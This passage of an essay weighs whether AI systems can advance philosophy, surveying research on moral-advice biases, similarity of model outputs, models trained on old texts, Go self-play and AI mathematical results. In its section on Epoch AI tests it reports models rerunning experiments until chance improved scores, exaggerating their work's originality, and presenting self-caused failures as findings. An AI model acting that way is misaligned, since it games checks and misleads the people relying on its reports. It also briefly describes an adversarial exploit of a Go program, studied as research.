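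In a second study, with nearly 500 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording so that the same action was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most of the models, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" either way, while the people did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" to "Should I divert the trolley?" and "no" again to "Should I leave the trolley on its course?". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases strongly in dilemmas closer to everyday life, while human participants showed neither.

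The models' tendency to say "no" is certainly a fault, since it leads to contradictory advice, but their preference for inaction may not be. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five would say that the models were right more often than the people were. The experiment can't settle that, because it shows only that the models' answers differed from those of a human sample.

The two biases also differ in whether pooling removes them. Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time to "Should I divert the trolley?" and 60% of the time to "Should I leave it on its course?" (invented figures). It favours diverting the trolley in 20% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second. Averaging the two gives 30%, which removes the bias towards answering "no". Any excessive preference for inaction remains, because it lowered both numbers.

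Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning to find the source of the two biases. Both probably arise when developers train models to be chatbots, rather than from predicting human text. Post-training seems to have added a fault that the human participants didn't have, which complicates the claim that a model inherits its mistakes from the people it learned from. Faults from post-training should be easier to fix than a widespread human error, because developers can change the training and test for contradictory answers without knowing which answer is right. But if several companies train their chatbots to be cautious in similar ways, asking several chatbots won't remove the bias. The models in the study date from about 2024, and later ones may behave differently.

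### How alike different models' answers are

Using many models in place of many philosophers would help most if the models thought differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests that had no single right answer. They measured similarity by comparing the directions of the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and those of unrelated texts score close to 0. Responses to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

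These scores are high partly because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Answering the same question therefore explained much of the apparent agreement, but not all of it, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Without human answers for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models' answers were more alike than people's.

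Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied that comparison. They took 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and had 23 models answer every request 50 times. The average similarity was:

| Pair of answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

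Different models were more alike than different people in all of the 13 languages except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were, and the other eight all included a very small model that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than switching people does.

Style could explain part of the gap between models and people. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, and chatbots tend to organise their answers in similar ways. Davey and colleagues checked that length and choice of embedding didn't explain the results for a single model answering repeatedly, but they didn't do the same for pairs of different models. They also used only models with downloadable weights, not the leading commercial ones.

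None of these three studies measured whether models make the same philosophical mistakes. Two essays on Frankfurt's example could reach opposite verdicts in nearly the same words, and their embeddings would probably be very close. Two others could make the same mistake in very different words. Even real agreement could mean that the models had all found the right answer. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is better evidence of shared error because their questions had answer keys, but the questions weren't philosophical.

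Even when models favour one answer, their other answers may vary widely. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The others included a pickpocket, a glacier, a calligrapher and more than thirty other comparisons, many of them from models that offered several metaphors at once. Changing the instructions reliably made the responses more varied. A vote among these responses would discard everything except the river, so someone looking for a neglected objection to compatibilism would do better to ask a model for many different objections and examine each one.

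## Evidence on recombining ideas and going beyond the training text

A vote can return only answers that some voter gave. A language model might do better, because it has learned from thousands of authors and can combine ideas that no single author held.

Philosophers have made progress by combining existing ideas. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that scientists choose between theories by several criteria, such as accuracy and simplicity, and that no single formula for weighing them is right. The philosopher Samir Okasha combined the two ideas in 2011, 34 years after Kuhn's argument was published. He treated each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate, in which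 case Arrow's theorem seems to show that there is no acceptable formula at all.

A model could surpass every author it learned from by selecting the right expert for each question, by combining what different experts know, or by forming a concept that none of them had. Evidence for one of these abilities isn't evidence for the others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests selection and combination in an artificial world where the researchers know every answer.

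### Selecting the right expert

The researchers replaced the names in a network of real facts with invented ones, so that no model could know the answers from pretraining. They created imaginary experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts, written in simple sentences such as "The birthplace of Arlen Voss is Tarrin" (an invented example).

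When the experts' errors were independent, the model surpassed them easily, as in the chess study. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, it completed over 80% of them correctly at temperature 0.

Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better write more on the subject. To test this, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and varied how closely the experts kept to the fields they knew. An expert's chance of writing down a given fact was

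α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the share of that field the expert has right and α, between 0 and 1, is how strictly experts keep to what they know. If α is 1, someone who is right about 90% of a field writes down its facts nine times as often as someone who is right about 10%. At 0.8, the ratio falls to about three. The model's accuracy rose with α and with the number of experts. With enough experts it became nearly perfect, even when each of them knew just 1% of the facts.

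Unlike the cancelling of errors, selection doesn't need a low temperature. Suppose a Kant scholar answers 90% of questions about Kant correctly but only 50% of those about free will, and a specialist on free will does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a model at a temperature of 1 would score

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

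The model would score 70% if both experts wrote equal amounts of text on each subject, and 58% if each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject. For two experts, the paper proves that a model can beat both in this way only if the one who writes more about a question tends to answer it better.

That condition probably holds for questions about what Kant wrote, since the people who publish most on his work have usually studied it most closely. It's much less certain for contested questions such as whether God exists, where specialists may have held their views before they entered the field.

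### Combining what different experts know

For the harder test, the researchers asked questions that no expert could answer alone. One expert might know that Voss's teacher is Mira Sol, and another that Sol's birthplace is Orrin, but neither can say where Voss's teacher comes from. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on the single facts. They added two-step facts that lay within one expert's field, so that the model could learn the form of the question, and tested it on two-step questions that crossed fields:

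| Method | Correct answers across fields |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts, such as naming the most common place | 20% |
| Training on single facts and 80,000 two-step facts | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts reworded in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step before answering | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so it usually had both parts of the answer but failed to combine them. Adding more two-step examples steadily improved the results, but the experts could supply only a limited number. Writing out the intermediate step helped most because, according to the paper, it turns combination back into selection. Each step is known by some expert, so the model only has to recall the steps in order.

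This is encouraging for philosophy, since current models write out long chains of reasoning. But the questions in the experiment specified which facts to join, whereas Okasha connected Arrow's theorem to Kuhn without being asked to. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 philosophical ideas, and nearly all are pointless. A model can try far more pairs than a person can, but it needs philosophical judgement to recognise the few worth pursuing.

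### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have now built AIs like the one Silver and Sutton imagined, confined to the thought of an earlier age. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-weight model trained only on texts published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about seven billion weights and a training cut-off of 1913.

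Such models offer a way to test whether a machine can get beyond its sources, because people know what came after those sources. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. A scan of a Victorian book may include a modern introduction, and the example answers used to turn a base model into a chatbot normally come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues filtered their texts heavily by date and restricted the example answers to words that occur in the historical documents. They also built a test of 2,344 events to check what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cut-off date. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising the events in a *New York Times* "On This Day" feature were to talkie. If an event from after 1930 didn't surprise the model, the cause could be a leak or a good forecast, and the score alone doesn't show which.

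According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. These are poor forecasts, but plenty of people in 1930 would have made similar ones, and a model that predicts their writing should too. Discoveries that follow from what people already knew are a better test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, because nobody could have deduced the next century of history from what had been written by 1930.

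*Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to find out whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics. The model produced some near misses, but Hla judged that they came from matching plausible ideas rather than from physical intuition.

These results are weak evidence of a ceiling, because the models are small and so little old text is available to train them. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens and TypewriterLM on 54 billion. Qin and colleagues trained their small models from scratch on 5.4 trillion, about 20 times as many as talkie and 100 times as many as TypewriterLM. We can't infer much from a failure by Hla's model about what a leading model could do if it somehow kept its abilities but had only Victorian knowledge.

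Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more demanding version. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggests training an AI on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Many of the ideas needed were available by 1911, including special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Einstein still needed several more years and the help of a mathematician, Marcel Grossmann, to put them together.

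### A philosophical version of the test

A natural choice for philosophy is Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of 1963. A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had recently defined knowledge in roughly the same way, as a true belief that a person has good reason to hold. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but hardly any philosopher would call it knowledge.

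Most of what Gettier needed was already in print. In 1948 Bertrand Russell had shown that a true belief isn't always knowledge, using the example of a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. The only remaining step was to notice that the man also has good reason to trust the clock, which makes the case a counterexample to Ayer's and Chisholm's definitions of knowledge. A model trained on text up to 1962 could find this counterexample just by combining ideas already in that text.

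This would be harder for Talkie and TypewriterLM, because their training text ends before the clock example appeared. But Russell's *Problems of Philosophy*, from 1912, has a similar case. A man correctly believes that the last prime minister's name began with B, but he is thinking of Balfour, and the last prime minister was actually Campbell-Bannerman. Someone could give either model the definition of knowledge and ask for an assessment.

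Asking for a counterexample gives away that there is one, so it would be fairer to present many old theses, including some that have survived, and ask which ones fail. Grading would be fairly easy, because most readers accept a case like the stopped clock once someone has described it. But that agreement also means the test would measure skill at finding counterexamples much better than judgement on disputes like the one over Frankfurt's example.

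Current models can't take this test, because their training data contains many discussions of Gettier. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid the same difficulty in science by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology. This stops a model from relying on familiar names, but the model may still recognise the problem, just as a philosopher would recognise the stopped-clock case in a story about a broken thermometer.

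### Forming new concepts

Gettier used only concepts that Ayer's readers already had, so Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures are a better example of conceptual change. Most philosophers at the time assumed that a truth is necessary only if people can know it without observation. Kripke argued that a proper name picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists, and introduced the term "rigid designator" for such expressions. If he is right, "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which uses two ancient names for Venus, is a necessary truth that astronomers had to discover by observation. Kripke built on earlier logic, so the difference between combining ideas and forming a new one is partly a matter of degree. But later philosophers could start from the new concept instead of rebuilding it each time.

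In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack a mechanism for this kind of step. He grants that models are good at induction, or finding patterns in data, and are quickly mastering deduction, but he thinks they lack abduction, which means coming up with a new hypothesis to explain something. His main example is general relativity. Einstein had few observations to go on, so the theory can't have come from compressing a lot of data into a simple pattern. Philosophers often have no new data, so if Zahavy is right, models should be much better at criticising theories than at inventing them.

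Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that imitation can't teach a model to learn in the open-ended way people do. Someone who works on free will for ten years keeps learning, and their work in the tenth year depends on what they learned in the first nine. A model trained to imitate them ends up with fixed weights, and would have to reproduce the effects of ten years of learning without changing those weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it. This goes further than Dai's worry that philosophers don't write down how their thinking changes, because Byrnes expects that even a complete record wouldn't help.

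Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. A user puts several linear algebra textbooks into the prompt and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail because the subject involves many concepts that are new to it and depend on one another. For example, a reader can't follow a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices first.

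The prediction is based on how language models are built. To choose each token, a model passes information once through a fixed stack of layers, and the lower layers can't use anything that the higher ones have worked out. A model that learned about matrices in training can use the concept from the start, but one that encounters them only in the prompt must work out what they are, then what multiplying them means, then what an eigenvector is, all before the last layer. A student with the same textbooks would also be lost at first, but some weeks of study would change her brain so that she could understand them.

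In the main reply under Byrnes's post, a commenter argued that a model can write down what it has worked out and then take that text as new input, starting at its lowest layers, so each new explanation can build on the last. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, and that real textbooks already contain good explanations. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, and to notice when it hasn't understood something and try another approach. But he conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

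Others suggested changing the weights. A model could study new material in its prompt, write texts that use the new concepts, and then train on those texts. One commenter pointed to February 2026 work by the company Sakana, which trained a second network to turn a document directly into an adjustment to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't think this was the kind of learning he meant. He added that if retraining did work, the learning would come from the program that updates the weights, not from imitation. That is a fair defence of his claim about imitation, but it leaves open whether AI systems in general could learn new philosophy this way.

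Byrnes's other evidence was mostly indirect. He mentioned the billions of dollars companies spend on training data, and reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is very original. He also wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. AI has since produced much more new mathematics, which weakens this last point, although a proof can solve a famous problem by combining known ideas.

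Byrnes said nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. Talkie appeared a month later and makes a small version possible. Someone could give it Kripke's lectures, which it can't have learned from, and see whether it can answer objections Kripke doesn't discuss. Success would count strongly against Byrnes, but failure would be harder to interpret, because talkie might do just as badly with objections to a book from 1912.

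Even if Byrnes is right, a model could contribute a lot to philosophy. One commenter argued that AI research still has plenty of easy discoveries that need hardly any new concepts. The same may be true of free will, where many of the disputed arguments, including Frankfurt's, use terms philosophers have had for centuries. A limit on new concepts would matter most if the remaining problems are hard because everyone is thinking about them in the wrong terms.

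### Do current models have new ideas?

The leading models also have training cut-offs, though recent ones, so researchers can test them on discoveries published later. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, did this for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. They asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method of post-training, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared the results with a method from a paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

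Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gains on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have developed it by copying older methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated the originality of their work in their reports.

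The models also had trouble carrying out ideas. Newer models that had probably learned about the published method in training still couldn't match its results. Carrying out an idea is easier in philosophy, where a counterexample needs no computing time, but exaggeration is harder to detect. The scores exposed it in this study, whereas only a reader who knows the literature can catch an essay that presents an old objection to compatibilism as a new one.

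Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

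Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on the next round, which included stronger models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks, none of which was philosophical. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. These may be habits rather than limits on what the models can do. A model that stops at its first idea might find a better one if a user asked for twenty, and post-training could reward it for continuing to look.

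The models in that round also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for any plan to have a model generate thousands of combinations of philosophical ideas and choose the best ones itself.

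## How AI went beyond human examples in games and mathematics

The rules of Go determine who won a game, and a program can check a mathematical proof, so a model doesn't have to judge its own ideas in either field. In both, AI systems have gone far beyond the people they first learned from.

### Learning Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A computer can't search all the possible continuations, so it needs a way to judge which moves are promising. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes how David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind first trained their program AlphaGo to do this by imitating people. A network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an online server, until it could predict 57% of their moves. A copy of the network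 then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the winner's moves. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people.

During a game, AlphaGo also looked ahead by playing out possible continuations. The imitator was more useful than the stronger copy for suggesting which moves to examine. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on the one it rated best.

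In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Many commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times, so a model that only imitated people, and almost always chose their most likely moves, would never have played it.

AlphaGo Zero dispensed with human games. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it only the rules, and it began by playing at random against itself. In each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and forecasts who will win. The program then looks ahead, which usually reveals that some moves are better than they first seemed. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the training loss for each position is

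loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the final result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of z, p(a) is the probability the network gave move a before the search, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but 60% of the search goes to that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from better guesses.

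The second term has the same form as the loss in pretraining, so AlphaGo Zero also learned by copying, but it copied the results of its own search. The first term penalized the network when its forecasts differed from who actually won. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

The researchers also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. AlphaGo Zero also better predicted who had won the professionals' games. Predicting what experts will do is therefore a different skill from doing the task well, and past a certain point the two can conflict. Similarly, an AI that became very good at philosophy might get worse at predicting what philosophers write.

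Self-play can leave gaps in a program's skill even when it is always clear who won. AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn early. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that had learned mostly from self-play. Pelrine used a strategy that researchers had found by training a second program to beat the first. The strategy was to slowly encircle a large ring of the program's stones, a threat that most club players would notice. The program had played millions of games against opponents with the same blind spot, so none of them had exploited it. A blind spot in philosophy could last much longer, because no opponent can prove it exists by winning.

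### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers can judge a language model's output during training, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. But a language model can't start from random play, because random tokens would almost never form a correct proof that training could reward. It has to start from what it learned by predicting human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

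They often measure this by success within k attempts, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail a single attempt. In 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Training that raises its success rate on one attempt from 2% to 90% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem.

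Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they came from. With many attempts, often hundreds, the base models overtook them. Base models could get some of these answers by luck, so the researchers read their reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution in most cases. They concluded that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

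Two problems with invented success rates show how a model can improve and narrow at once:

| | Easier problem, one attempt | Harder problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | Almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The model learns less from the harder problem because its attempts seldom earn a reward. If it succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of including at least one correct answer. In the other 85% of groups, every attempt scores zero, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing its behavior.

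Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. They also took measures to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model solved nearly all of some puzzles that the original model had failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. In mathematics, where the original model was already good, training sometimes narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

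The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) offer one account of what longer training can add. They taught a model some invented operations with meaningless names, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences that it had never practised. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same problems didn't have this effect. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. The model trained on invented experts did so poorly at this kind of combination, though Yuan's problems still specified what to combine.

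Aayush Karan and Yilun Du strengthened the sceptics' case in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by matching much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without further training. Their method favoured answers to which a base model gave a high probability as a whole, rather than choosing the most probable token at each step. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, it came close to reinforcement learning and sometimes did better. It needs no checkable answers, so anyone could try it on questions about free will. But in philosophy the most probable argument may just be the most popular one, in which case the method would produce the conventional view more reliably.

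In long arguments, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can have almost the same effect as giving it a new ability. Suppose a proof has 100 essential steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so no practical number of attempts would be enough. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, the chance rises to about 0.6%, and at least one of 256 attempts would succeed 78% of the time.

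Reliability on the first attempt also matters more in philosophy than in mathematics. A model that produces a sound answer 2% of the time will produce about five in 256 attempts. A proof checker can find the five sound proofs, but a person would have to read all 256 objections to compatibilism and recognise the good ones.

### The mathematical record of 2026

According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the best news about AI in mathematics in mid-2025 was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched the top high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad problems already had solutions, but in 2026 AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had not been able to solve.

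By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced results on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing needed to find them would have cost a customer about $2,000. A newer model, whose training began on 28 August, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 others by 21 September, as OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports. (The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A million-dollar prize had been on offer since 2000 for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth.)

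On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Claude helped. Because a mathematician worked with the models throughout, this proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than a result Anthropic published twelve days later.

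That result settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling, as a rotation does. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat space, such as a line through the origin, whose points stay inside it when the operator moves them. In finite-dimensional spaces with complex coordinates, every operator has one, which mathematicians use to break complicated operators into simpler pieces. The problem is whether the same holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting for quantum mechanics, for operators that have a limit on the factor by which they stretch points.

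Experienced mathematicians had announced that every operator has an invariant subspace (apart from the whole space and the single point zero, which don't count). *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo presented a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after colleagues found a gap within days. Per Enflo posted another proof in 2023, which other mathematicians haven't validated. Claude proved the opposite in five pages by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

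While working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result in which OpenAI's model had solved an easier version. That construction kept certain blocks of the operator separate. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small disturbances, and found the full proof nine days later, on 14 November. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the operator as a limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Claude's work involved recombination as well as discovery, and part of what it combined came from another AI.

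The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a closer parallel to correcting a popular mistake in philosophy. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. The hypothesis was that any method would need at least cⁿ steps on the hardest lists, for some fixed c greater than 1. OpenAI's AI disproved it, and a computer has checked the proof. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

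Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years, and many published results assumed it or its stronger version. A model that predicts what computer scientists write should treat the hypothesis as probably true. Yet the models found an algorithm that proves it false. So a model can discover a widely shared mistake in its training text, at least where the correct answer can be proved.

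These successes are part of a wider pattern. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does not seem to succeed mainly by trying huge numbers of cases until it finds a counterexample. This matters for philosophy, which requires more than finding counterexamples. A model that was good at nothing else might produce cases like Gettier's without producing a theory of knowledge.

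A separate set of results gives almost the same proportion. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a very high rate for open problems, but it depends on having some way to discard the failures. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, and 42% came with a version that a program had checked in full.

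It is harder to say how original the results are. The most celebrated of the October papers ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a large region where nobody had managed to before. The paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding one of his favourite techniques, which swaps one kind of geometric object for another, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. Okasha's use of Arrow's theorem was a similar achievement. It is less clear whether AI has also introduced concepts as fruitful as Kripke's rigid designators, partly because it takes years to find out how much other people can do with a new concept.

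### What the companies say about training

The AI companies have published much more about these proofs than about the training behind them. The fullest comments on training concern OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model. In an interview with Scientific American, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described reinforcement learning only in general terms. His colleague Sheryl Hsu added that the team had let the model think for hours rather than minutes, and that the gains were surprising.

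Two of their claims bear on premise 4, that skill with checkable problems won't carry over to philosophy. First, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the team hadn't trained the model specifically for olympiad problems, in a comment that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog. Second, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says the team used methods meant to improve reasoning in many subjects. Sequoia invests in OpenAI, and methods meant to work in many subjects may not do so. Still, olympiad answers are proofs in ordinary prose, which a program can't mark by comparing them with an answer key. Hsu says a colleague graded the answers to the team's own test problems.

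Research-level proofs raise the same difficulty. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. So AI's success in mathematics has extended beyond problems with numerical answers. But mathematicians who read a proof carefully nearly always come to agree about whether it works, unlike philosophers who read Frankfurt carefully.

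Longer thinking might transfer to philosophy more easily than the training does. OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models show that scores on competition mathematics rose from about 20% to 80% when the models had roughly 100 times as much computing for each answer. Comparable gains from reinforcement learning took around 10,000 times as much computing for training. A model can spend just as long thinking about free will as about prime numbers, but the extra time helps in mathematics because the model can notice that a calculation doesn't work and try something else. If it never notices a flaw in a philosophical argument, it will only write a longer defence of it.

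The best direct evidence on transfer comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025). They tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that improved in mathematics did not improve much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics in different ways. Copies that imitated worked solutions often lost some general ability, while copies trained by reinforcement learning kept it and also improved in other subjects. This counts against the strongest form of premise 4. However, the other subjects included science questions, programming and planning, nearly all of which have answers that someone can check.

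AI has recently done less well on open-ended work. Epoch AI got disappointing results when it tested models on its own staff's work, within weeks of these mathematical breakthroughs. The companies' internal models may be stronger than the ones Epoch could test, but even the public models should have done better if mathematical ability carried over fully to choosing good questions and recognising important findings.

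### Is philosophy different from the sciences?

Dai and the philosopher Timothy Williamson disagree about whether to expect progress in science and mathematics to extend to philosophy. Dai doubts it because people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. He points to two formal accounts that have no philosophical counterpart. One is axiomatic set theory, which states rules from which nearly all of mathematics follows. The other is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from observations. It assigns each computer program that could have produced the observations a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can run the full method, because there are infinitely many programs, but it gives a fairly precise idea of what good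 learning would be.

Dai challenges anyone who considers philosophy a science to produce something like this for philosophy. Without it, he thinks, it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same AI methods worked equally well for both.

Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. Williamson thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through the work of thousands of researchers rather than a few visionaries. Williamson defends this view mostly by rejecting supposed differences, such as that philosophers study concepts while scientists study the world, arguing that each is either trivial or misdescribes one side.

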